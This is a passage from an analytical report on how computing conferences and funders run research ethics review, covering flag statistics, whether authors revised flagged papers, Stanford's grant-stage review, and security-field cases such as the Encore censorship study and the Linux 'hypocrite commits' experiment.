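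For ACL's 2024 conference, reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) gives results for 56 papers. Four received a recommendation to reject, 27 had major issues, 24 had minor issues, and one had none. At NeurIPS in 2021, by comparison, more than a third of the papers examined had no issues according to both of their ethics reviewers. Sorting the flags first seems to save specialists a lot of work, although a chair who has selected a paper for review may be more inclined to find something wrong with it.

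ACL's conferences have also intervened more often than NeurIPS. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* records that ethics reviewers examined 113 papers at the society's 2021 North American conference, and that the conference accepted 15 of them conditionally and rejected four on ethical grounds. Those 19 papers were 17 percent of the ones examined, compared with under 4 percent at NeurIPS that year. Part of the difference probably comes from how the conferences sort papers.

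A permanent committee also makes somebody responsible for keeping records. ACL asks conference ethics chairs to document how many papers they reviewed, accepted conditionally and rejected, so that their successors can plan. It also advises them to assign papers to ethics reviewers in a different country from the authors, because institutions or governments may put pressure on reviewers. But ACL still relies mainly on ordinary reviewers to notice problems, so its committee does little about the papers they miss.

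### Which dangers reviewers look for

Reviewers could choose several concerns for one paper. The table shows how many main-track papers they flagged for each.

| Concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
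| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| All flagged papers | 265 | 362 | 395 |

The sharp rise in 2023 is partly due to a change in the review form. In 2022, reviewers named no concern for 80 papers and chose "I don't know" for 38. NeurIPS removed both options in 2023.

Many of the problems behind these numbers involve data about people. Authors had collected personal information without consent, ignored copyright, treated crowdworkers badly or failed to get IRB approval. At FAccT, ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, the most common reason for the 45 flags in 2025 was that a paper did not mention review by an ethics committee (FAccT, 2025). Reviewers can spot such an omission without predicting anything.

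Ethics reviewers have also dealt with harmful uses, which in 2021 included surveillance by face or voice recognition, police profiling, and programs that generate realistic fake text, images or voices. Some researchers had found ways to attack AI systems already in public use and not properly warned the operators before publishing.

The instructions mention dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, but the published results hardly do. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse, and the 2024 guidelines mention autonomous weapons. The form has no separate category for either danger, and the organisers' reports for 2021 to 2023 describe no paper that raised either. Such cases may exist among the many confidential reviews.

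Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is even harder to find. The closest match is a principle in the 2023 guidelines, "Governable AI", which says designers should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The code of ethics has no equivalent, and none of the published results mention a case of it.

This is partly because a single paper is a poor place to look for such risks, as Shevlane's argument about impact statements suggests. The conferences' rules also direct reviewers' attention elsewhere. In 2023, ICLR sent papers about potentially biased models, including large language models, to its ethics committee only if the authors had deployed the system or there was immediate harm. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms"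 of the field. This test can identify an unusually careless study, but if a whole field gradually builds more dangerous systems, each paper can stay within the norms of its time, and nobody will have a reason to flag it.

### Education or policing?

The organisers would object to judging ethics review by how many papers it stops. Bengio and colleagues wrote that reviews were "meant to be educational, not prohibitive" and were intended to prompt reflection. This is why, in 2021, NeurIPS gave ethics reviews even to papers that had no chance of acceptance. In 2026 it still described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive.

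There are good reasons for this restraint. Luccioni and colleagues note that laws and access to IRBs differ greatly between countries, so a strict rule could punish researchers for where they work. The *Computational Complexity* blogger could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used for its four rejections in 2020, and warned that there was "a fine line" between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because of their research questions. Because flags are so inconsistent, a harsh penalty would also fall on some authors and spare others who had done the same thing.

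Inconsistent flagging also limits how much ethics review can teach, because most authors who make a given mistake will never hear about it. Authors replied to only 140 (31 percent) of the 452 ethics reviews in 2021. Some of them said the feedback was helpful and made significant improvements to their papers. Others may have learned something without replying. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their internal ethics reviews. Internal reviews could have more influence than a conference does, since they can take place before a project starts.

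If ethics review is meant to educate authors, the best test is what they do once the conference has no more power over their paper. Nishi and colleagues examined this by following rejected papers to later versions.

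## Do authors change their research after an ethics flag?

ICLR is the best place to look because it publishes every submission with its reviews, including the papers it rejects. Nishi and colleagues searched 185,194 reviews of 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 papers flagged for ethics. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, after which the reviewers who had raised the concerns had no more influence over the work.

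The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for later versions of each paper. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of authors before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. This produced 6,618 candidates, which they ranked by how closely the titles, authors, abstracts and dates matched. They read the 601 best-matching pairs themselves and concluded that 446 of the matches were later versions of the same project.

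### What authors changed

For each of the 446 pairs, the researchers found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put the pair in one of five categories.

| Change after the flag | What it includes | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observable change | Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | New wording about limitations, harms or claims | 153 | 34% |
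| Procedures and methods | Both of the kinds below | 57 | 13% |
| Primarily procedures | Consent, access, release or oversight | 14 | 3% |
| Primarily methods | Data, models, evaluations or experimental design | 5 | 1% |

Authors changed their procedures in 76 cases, or 17 percent. Some removed information that identified people, some obtained consent or IRB approval, and others added safety evaluations or restricted access to their data. If a reviewer had flagged the student's voice imitation program, giving the code only to researchers who identify themselves would count as a change of procedure, but adding a paragraph about telephone fraud would count as rhetorical.

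The 17 percent figure may somewhat understate how often authors respond to justified flags, because some flags were probably mistaken and called for no change. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no issue in about 35 percent of the flagged papers they examined. If the same share of these ICLR flags was unfounded, and none of the papers concerned changed, then authors made real changes in 76 of about 290 justified cases, or 26 percent. In nearly three quarters of the justified cases, authors would still have changed only the wording or nothing at all.

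The categories also depend on judgement. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they did not report how often they agreed. A team that had IRB approval all along but first mentioned it in the second version could easily be mistaken for one that got approval between versions.

### Promises made during review

To find out why so little changed, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen for variety rather than at random. During review, authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and sometimes partly conceded it, but the concessions were missing from the later version. ICLR's reviewers can raise their scores during the discussion period, so authors have a reason to be agreeable until the decision and much less reason afterwards. Nishi and colleagues don't say how many of the 25 cases followed this pattern,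 so their study is better evidence that the pattern exists than that it is typical.

Authors may also have forgotten the ethical concern because it had little to do with why their papers were rejected. The other reviewers usually wrote about technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while those who had not flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. An author who wanted to do better at the next conference would have good reason to start with the technical complaints.

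The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One had added tables and metrics and thought that reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the abstract and introduction but barely changed the methods, and compared peer review to a coin flip. The third agreed that several of the concerns were fair, cut part of the paper, and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, but still said the main criticism was about presentation. Three interviews are too few to generalize to all 1,857 papers. But the third shows that authors will sometimes do expensive new work between submissions, so cost alone does not explain why most authors left their methods unchanged.

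### What the study could not see

Authors normally revise a rejected paper, and some would have added a safety evaluation or removed personal data without a flag. Nishi and colleagues did not follow unflagged papers, so nobody knows how many of the 76 changes the flags caused. A comparison would be feasible because reviewers flag papers so inconsistently, as Beygelzimer and colleagues found at NeurIPS, that many unflagged papers must have the same problems as flagged ones. Someone could trace flagged and unflagged rejected papers on the same subjects and count how many in each group added safeguards.

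The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors may have changed more, because the conference still had some power over them while they were revising.

The largest gap is the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers that the researchers could not match to a later version. Some authors may have abandoned these projects because of the flag, which would be a stronger effect than any in the first table. The next table shows how much the overall result depends on what happened to these papers.

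| Share of untraced projects dropped or altered because of the flag | Projects affected, including the 76 | Share of all 1,857 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 4% |
| One in ten | 217 | 12% |
| The same as among traced papers (17%) | 316 | 17% |
| All | 1,487 | 80% |

Even the first row assumes that flags caused all 76 visible changes, so the true minimum is lower than 4 percent.

The highest figure is not believable. Researchers abandon papers for many ordinary reasons, such as poor results, a student's graduation or a rival who publishes first. The search must also have missed some papers that came out under new titles. Of the 2,498 flags, 1,100 date from the 2026 conference, which left many authors only a few months to revise and publish again.

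The lowest figure is also unlikely, because it would mean that none of the 1,411 projects ended or changed course over an ethical objection, and researchers say in interviews that this happens. The true figure is probably much closer to the bottom of the range than the top, since a single reviewer's objection, among several reviews about technical matters, is a weak reason to give up a year's work.

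### Why researchers put off thinking about harm

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists who worked on applied research at ten North American universities. All of them said it was important to anticipate the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none. The interviewees mostly considered consequences when a grant application, an IRB or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

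Eighteen of the 20 researchers said their own research had had unintended consequences, and 13 said this had affected later decisions. Three of them had ended a project or dropped an idea. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work, and another recalled a supervisor turning down an idea because it could be misused. Neither decision would appear in a study of published papers.

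Researchers gave Do and colleagues several reasons for not anticipating harm from their work. They had no established method or guidelines for doing so. They were also under pressure to publish, and thinking about harm delays the next result. Many thought their prototypes were too far from public use to matter, although the interviewers had chosen them because their work could reach the public, and nine had already released products. Others believed that good intentions made harm unlikely. Some relied on their IRB, but under American federal rules, IRBs should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results.

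Some students and supervisors also left responsibility to each other. Several professors believed students were well prepared because they now take ethics courses, while some students assumed their supervisors had already checked the project for possible harms.

Company researchers describe similar habits. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 current or former technology company employees who publish research. Sixteen said they began to think about a paper's impact statement only when the deadline was close. One explained that unless a project was about to become part of a product, people felt that "this conversation can wait". By that stage, the product often belonged to another team. Researchers said they didn't always know whether or how the company would use their work, and many thought the product team should deal with any harm.

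Junior staff were especially reluctant to speak. One worried that the face-swapping software they were working on would be misused, particularly by users under 18, but said nothing because the manager was excited about the project. Another researcher said that layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged colleagues from raising problems. All but two of the 25 also confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. This may be partly why authors answer ethics reviewers' questions about misuse with details about consent and privacy.

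An expert who reviews such assessments at a company told Deng and colleagues that the assessments improved drastically once researchers learned that their managers and some senior executives would read them. This is one person's impression, but it fits the ICLR evidence that authors respond to ethical criticism while someone whose opinion matters to them is reading.

Computer security researchers seem to consider ethics earlier. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, interviewed 24 of them, and most said they thought about ethics while designing a project. Several had dropped ideas before starting. One wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but could not see how to do it ethically on a university network. Another had rejected proposals to deceive cybercriminals in order to study them. People who agree to an interview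 about ethics are probably more careful than their colleagues. But security researchers also have a practical reason to think early, because an experiment on a live system can do damage immediately. The possible harm from a voice imitation program comes later and through other people, so the student can postpone the question.

These interviews cannot show how common abandoned projects are. They do suggest that researchers mostly drop ideas at the beginning, when a supervisor's doubt is enough and little work is lost, rather than at the end, when a conference might flag the paper.

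### Reviewing a project before it gets money

*The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* (2023), from the University of Washington, recommends that researchers start asking about harm when they formulate the problem, because they can still change direction. It is difficult to make busy people do this, but Stanford University found a way in 2020, when a large AI grant programme agreed not to release money until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review.

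*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review works. Applicants attach a statement, usually a page or more, about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain which principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce these risks, and how their own design applies them. The organisers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

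The grant programme first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. Two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field, such as philosophy or history. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The whole panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond, and the panel's chairs work with these applicants until there is an acceptable plan. The panel can recommend against funding, but the grant programme makes the final decision.

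Most funders ask mainly about public benefit, which, as Prunkl and colleagues point out, gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

In its first year the Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond, and it eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

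Some of the resulting commitments affected the design. After the panel asked whether schools might use AI tutors to replace teachers, the team building them promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present. Other commitments were mainly about wording. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work had to consider that employers might use them for surveillance, and it promised to explain the importance of its privacy protections in every paper. The panel accepted this, although a promise about future papers would count as rhetorical in the ICLR study.

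Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers with small grants who had gone through Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. The 95 percent confidence interval is 37 to 77 percent, so the true share could be a minority or a large majority.

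In the interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change. Six more expected the review to shape their work, but it was too early to say how. One said the panel's comments on data collection might have made a difference, but the team had already collected its data.

Four in 16 is not much better than the 17 percent at ICLR, and it relies on researchers' own accounts, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared documents. But one of the four, an engineering team that had planned to study well-being in buildings, told the interviewers that it might reorganise the whole project around privacy. A conference can hardly produce that kind of change, because authors with a finished paper cannot change their main question without starting again.

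The evaluation has other weaknesses. Bernstein and colleagues designed the process they were evaluating, though outside researchers conducted the interviews. They had no record of what applicants thought or did before the review, and a few had applied to the programme partly because it included the review. A university with several grant programmes could get better evidence by introducing the review in some of them first.

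By late 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a submission to the NSF from Stanford's AI institute and scholars who work on the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was a concern in 80 percent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. Misuse came up far more often than in the flags at NeurIPS, perhaps because the panel reads every proposal and asks about misuse directly.

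In one project, similar to the drug discovery software that generated nerve agents, researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An example in the instructions made them realise that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel asked for more. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the researchers decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for further help. The panel then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A reviewer who saw only the finished paper could have asked for a warning, but it would have been too late to influence how the researchers built the tool.

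### The costs of early review

*Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025), co-written by some of the organisers of Stanford's review, warns that the process takes academics a lot of work, can slow down grants, and could become a checklist as it grows. One engineer who had to respond to the panel more than once already found it "a little bit like busy work".

The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme offers a larger precedent. It applied an ethics review to every proposal it was considering for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants filled in a checklist, and two or more independent experts examined the proposals that needed closer review. At the European Research Council, staff first screened out the proposals that did not. For complex cases, the council also writes researchers' promises into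 the grant contract, as Waeiss and colleagues report. This addresses the problem of broken promises in the ICLR study, because a funder can enforce a contract after the review ends.

Some Stanford researchers were uneasy about giving such a panel power over their funding. Eleven of the 16 interviewees agreed to some extent that it should be able to reject an especially unethical proposal, though five of them wanted it to put discussion first. Several engineers objected that fear of harm could stop people from studying important questions, including how dangerous a technology is. Bernstein and colleagues reply that academic freedom is safe because researchers can find money elsewhere. That is a fair answer for one programme at one university, but it would no longer hold if most funders adopted the same system, and it also means that a determined researcher can avoid the review.

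Computing societies cannot simply copy Stanford, since they do not fund most of the research they publish. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that ACM might one day adopt something similar, noting that it has a code of ethics "but few processes of ethics". Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, early enough for reviewers to question the data collection before it happens. But authors often don't know a year ahead which conference they will choose, and many would hesitate to describe an unfinished idea to possible competitors. Some company researchers refused to test an impact assessment form for Deng and colleagues for this reason. A voluntary advice service would be easier to start, and many of the security researchers who spoke to Sri Ramulu and colleagues wanted one, though they did not know who would staff or pay for it.

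### Should a flag follow a paper?

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is less demanding. Authors who submit a rejected paper to another conference would confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, its category, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the issue. The ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier review, its scores or the conference it came from, so the flag should not prejudice their view of the science.

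When a paper goes to a new group of reviewers, they are unlikely to flag it again, so authors can drop a concession they made earlier with little consequence. If the new reviewers were told about the original concern, authors would expect to have to explain themselves again, and more of them might keep their promises.

The main drawback is that mistaken flags would follow papers too. An author with an overcautious reviewer would have to defend the paper at every conference, even if similar papers were never flagged. Some reviewers might also hesitate to raise a legitimate concern if they knew it could follow a student for years.

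The workload for ethics reviewers would be considerable. If ICLR rejects flagged papers at its usual rate of about 74 percent, its 1,100 flags in 2026 would leave roughly 800 rejected papers with something to disclose. If each ethics reviewer took five papers, the limit at NeurIPS, other conferences would need at least 160 volunteers to read them all once. Many of these papers would never be resubmitted, but other large conferences would add their own rejected papers to the total.

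Both problems would shrink if a flag stayed with a paper only when an ethics specialist had confirmed it. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw an issue in about 39 percent of the papers they examined. At that rate, about 320 of the 800 papers would carry a flag, and their authors would be responding to a specialist's judgement instead of one reviewer's hunch. However, a specialist would have to look at every flagged paper the first time, including those certain to be rejected, as happened at NeurIPS in 2021.

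Ensuring that authors answer honestly would be harder. NeurIPS keeps most rejected papers private, so another conference could not tell whether an author had concealed a flag, and the burden would fall only on honest authors. ICLR's reviews are public, and Nishi and colleagues have shown that researchers can match many of its rejected papers to later versions. A conference could therefore try the idea first on papers previously submitted to ICLR and check the authors' answers against the public record.

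## What changed in computer security research after public scandals?

Security researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they think about ethics while designing a project, which is earlier than most computer scientists do. Their field also has some of the strictest ethics rules in computing. Its four leading conferences are the USENIX association's Security Symposium (USENIX Security), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Before 2013, none of their calls for papers mentioned research ethics. By 2025, USENIX Security was rejecting papers that had no ethics section. Accounts of this change usually give two controversial studies a large role.

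### The Encore study

Encore, the 2015 censorship study that used people's browsers without their consent, relied on the normal ability of a web page to make a visitor's browser fetch something, such as an image, from another site. Its designers, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, therefore did not have to recruit volunteers in every country. Cooperating website owners added a short piece of code to their pages. The code made visitors' browsers request material from sites that might be blocked and report whether it arrived.

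The researchers had consulted their universities' IRBs, which did not object. SIGCOMM's committee printed a statement with the paper saying that it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that two ethics researchers later used the case to argue that IRBs lack the technical expertise to judge such work.

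Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior, and found them divided about publishing a paper with a public statement of ethical objections to it. One former programme chair saw the statement as a warning to others not to do similar work. Another senior researcher thought it set a bad precedent, and a third pointed out that preprints often circulate without it. Researchers whose paper carries a statement also lose little, since they still have a paper at a leading conference. But a public statement at least lets everyone read the objections. When a conference rejects a paper over ethics, the reasons normally stay confidential, and another team may run the same experiment.

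### The hypocrite commits study

Anyone can submit a patch, or proposed change, to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers called maintainers review the patches by email. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could exploit this open process to plant a security flaw.

Wu and Lu (2020) write in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* that they used a program to find three places in the Linux kernel where a vulnerability lacked only one condition. For each, they found a real but minor bug and wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that seemed to fix it but also supplied the missing condition. They say they then emailed the patches to the maintainers. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch, and sent a correct one. Cook (2021),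 quoting a report by the Linux advisory board on the kernel mailing list, adds that the researchers sent the patches under false identities in August 2020.

None of the flawed patches entered Linux. But the maintainers had not agreed to take part, and Wu and Lu admitted that the study had wasted the maintainers' time.

Reviewers at IEEE S&P scored the paper in the top 5 percent of submissions, according to the programme committee's later statement (IEEE S&P, 2021). One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up. The committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting because the reviews were so positive.

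Objections began in November 2020, when the authors posted their abstract on Twitter. A group of security professionals and academics sent the programme chairs a letter headed *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, which said that the researchers appeared to have experimented on open-source developers. Months after the experiment, the chairs asked the authors to consult their IRB, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research. The chairs kept the paper in the programme.

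In April 2021 the same research group sent the maintainers patches from another project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel developer, called them "obviously-incorrect" and banned the whole university from contributing, according to Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*. Kernel developers began an emergency review of the university's earlier contributions. The computer science department halted the research, according to MetaFilter's *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021).

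The researchers apologised within days. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), which the university published, they explained that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been looking out for the patches. The standard solution to this problem is to get permission from those in charge without warning the people being tested, as companies do when they send their staff fake phishing emails. Wu and Lu (2021) accepted in their letter withdrawing the paper that they should have approached the community's leaders first.

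By then the IEEE S&P committee was investigating the study in detail. It found that the researchers had given their IRB too little information and had violated established principles of research ethics. It also thought that an experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. The committee concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. Of the five patches the researchers sent, one had nothing to do with the study and another turned out to be valid. The maintainers rejected the other three, though not necessarily because they had spotted the planted flaws.

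The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper. In *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the Minnesota department apologised again and accepted the board's findings with one exception.

The Minnesota researchers faced much harsher consequences than the Encore researchers, although their study mainly took up some of the maintainers' time, while Encore could have got people into trouble with their governments. This is probably because the maintainers were organised, knew what had happened, and could punish the university directly, whereas most of the people whose browsers Encore used never found out. Public scandal therefore seems an unreliable way to identify the most dangerous research.

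### From the Menlo Report to ethics committees

Security researchers had been arguing about ethics since the 2000s, when some began studying botnets, networks of computers that criminals have taken over. They disagreed about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate a botnet, or to use personal data that somebody else had stolen and leaked. USENIX held workshops on these questions around 2010, and one person interviewed by Hantke and colleagues called the workshops "the kick-off for the Menlo Report".

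The Menlo Report (2012) adapts the 1979 Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for medical research, to research on computers and networks. Its four principles are respect for persons, which includes informed consent; beneficence, which means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms; justice, which means sharing burdens and benefits fairly; and respect for law and the public interest. Under the report, researchers should also consider people who are not subjects of a study but depend on the systems involved, such as the users of a network under test.

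The report took a long time to influence conference rules. Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, the oldest from 1998, and found no mention of the report until IEEE S&P cited it in 2022. USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention ethics, in one sentence in 2013. The table shows when each conference first mentioned ethics, who now examines ethical problems, and what share of its 2024 papers used ethics-related terms.

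| Conference | First mention of ethics in a call | Who examines flagged papers | Papers with ethics vocabulary, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | REC, since 2022 | 28.3% |
| NDSS | 2015 | REC | 20.7% |
| IEEE S&P | 2017 | REC, since 2022 | 23.0% |
| CCS | 2017 | Track chairs | 16.5% |

A research ethics committee (REC) examines papers that reviewers have flagged. USENIX's first REC had 15 experienced programme committee members. One or two REC members usually read each flagged paper, question its authors through the submission system, and make a recommendation to the programme chairs. In its 2021 statement, IEEE S&P said its new committee could reject papers itself, but the REC chairs who spoke to Hantke and colleagues said that RECs only advise.

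The new procedure would probably have caught the hypocrite commits paper before acceptance. IEEE S&P promised to give reviewers a box to tick for ethical concerns and to send every marked paper to the committee, including those with IRB approval. The committee member's stray comment would then have led to a proper examination, but the experiment would already have taken place. Several junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult an REC before starting a project, but most senior researchers who discussed the idea thought it would take too much work.

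Two senior researchers also recalled that an earlier advice service for authors had closed because few people used it. Many of the researchers interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues wanted to start another one, but it could also go unused, because the people who most need advice may not realise that they need it.

### The compulsory ethics section

RECs have the same problem, because they see only the papers that somebody flags. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the worst ethical problems occur in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". USENIX responded by requiring every author to write about ethics, much as NeurIPS had done with impact statements in 2020.

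The requirement took effect for the 2025 conference. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX rejected over 20 percent of papers in the first of two submission cycles, primarily because they had no ethics section. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the conference chairs' own figures, which are consistent with this but cover violations of any submission rule. The chairs rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions (14.7 percent) for such violations, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. Those 245 papers would be more than 20 percent of the first cycle if it had fewer than 1,225 submissions, about half of the year's total, which is plausible. The rate in the second cycle would then have been about 9 percent or less.

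Many of the rejected authors may have misunderstood the rule. In its original call, USENIX (2024) announced new ethics guidelines and an extra page for discussing ethics. Before the second cycle, USENIX specified that the discussion must be in its own section, directly before the references, and listed this as a change from the first cycle. The fall in rejections therefore shows that authors learned to include the section in their papers, but not whether their research became safer.

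The rules for 2026 ask for more thought. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), each paper needs an appendix of up to a page called "Ethical Considerations". Authors should normally do the following, or justify another approach:

1. Identify everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team.
2. Describe how the experiments and the publication could harm each of them or violate their rights.
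3. Say what they did to reduce these harms, and which harms remain.
4. Explain why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

USENIX warns authors against deciding what they want to do and then looking for an ethical argument to support it, the mistake Hellman later recognised in himself. It also says the right choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. Authors cannot rely on IRB approval or on earlier papers having used the same method. The chairs can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

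These rules would help the student with the voice imitation program more than ACM's code would, because she would have to defend publication as a separate decision and name the people who might receive fraudulent calls. But if she first read the rules after finishing her paper, she could still write a competent page in response without changing the program.

Hantke and colleagues heard evidence of both thoughtful and superficial compliance. More than half of their interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX's 2025 conference than for any other. But two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to use the same password everywhere. A programme chair said that "almost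 anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement, mainly because of the automatic rejections.

Inconsistent rules make this worse. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines from year to year, so an author who resubmits a rejected paper may have to rewrite the ethics section to follow different instructions. One interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds.

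Hantke and colleagues still recommend compulsory sections, but with a short checklist that would let researchers whose work is harmless certify that a longer discussion is unnecessary. They also want the conferences to share a single policy. One of the four researchers, Ben Stock, was a programme chair of USENIX Security 2026, so he judges the USENIX rule as an insider. Even so, the checklist is sensible, because a proof about encryption needs less explanation than an attack on a working hospital system.

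### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is an ethical practice in security research that is much more definite than a general duty to weigh harms. Suppose the student discovers that her program can fool the voice recognition a bank uses to identify customers. If she publishes immediately, thieves can use the method before the bank has a defence, but if she tells nobody, a thief may discover it independently. Under coordinated disclosure, she would tell the bank privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. If the flaw affected many banks, she could ask a public body such as the American cybersecurity agency CISA to coordinate the response.

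Security researchers and software companies developed what many academics still call responsible disclosure before conferences wrote it into their rules. By 2024, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security all described what they expected of authors who found vulnerabilities. In 2026, USENIX expected authors to report a flaw as soon as they discovered it and to state in the paper whom they had told and what happened. It could reject a paper if the authors had not reported the flaw before submitting and had no convincing reason for the delay.

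Researchers can have good reasons to depart from the usual timetable. Some manufacturers have published early despite agreeing to wait, and hardware can take much longer to fix than software. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that it was sometimes hard even to find out who was responsible for a piece of open-source software. But reviewers can usually ask when a flaw was reported and to whom, and authors who forgot to report one can often still do so during review.

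Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four conferences in 2024 and found that 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. This is evidence at the second level of change, procedures and methods, because reporting a flaw is something researchers do outside the paper. It does not prove that conference rules caused the disclosures, since nobody seems to have counted how many papers reported disclosure before the rules existed, and some researchers would have told the manufacturer anyway.

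### What the papers and interviews reveal

The broadest evidence of change is the papers' vocabulary. Hantke and colleagues searched the papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "institutional review". These were largely absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3 percent of papers by 2024. The researchers left out 2025 because USENIX's new requirement would have inflated the figure.

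A rise in vocabulary is only a change at the first level, and it could be partly due to a change in subject. Many more papers now study how people use security software, and such papers have always been more likely to discuss consent. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a discussion of ethics in 102 of the 116 papers from 2024 that involved human subjects, but in only 213 of the other 1,038, or about a fifth. Most of the 839 papers that did not discuss ethics offered proofs, system designs or detection methods and did not report specific vulnerabilities, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. Only 36 papers named the Menlo Report.

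Researchers' private decisions seem to go further than their papers suggest. One told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they had redesigned a network study because a standard scan might have crashed old equipment. Another had consulted network operators and lawyers before scanning large parts of the internet. Besides changing their methods, some interviewees had dropped project ideas. But all the interviewees had volunteered to talk about ethics, and most said they had learned it from supervisors, colleagues and experience, with little formal training.

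Two researchers' recollections also give a little evidence of how the field has changed. A senior researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that the field used to do "tons of research" on the full content of people's internet traffic, which was now much harder. Another, speaking to Hantke and colleagues, said of some questionable studies from 15 years earlier that "we can't do them today". Ethics is not the only possible explanation, because websites now encrypt most of their traffic, so researchers who record it learn less than they once did.

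### Scandal, rules or wider opinion?

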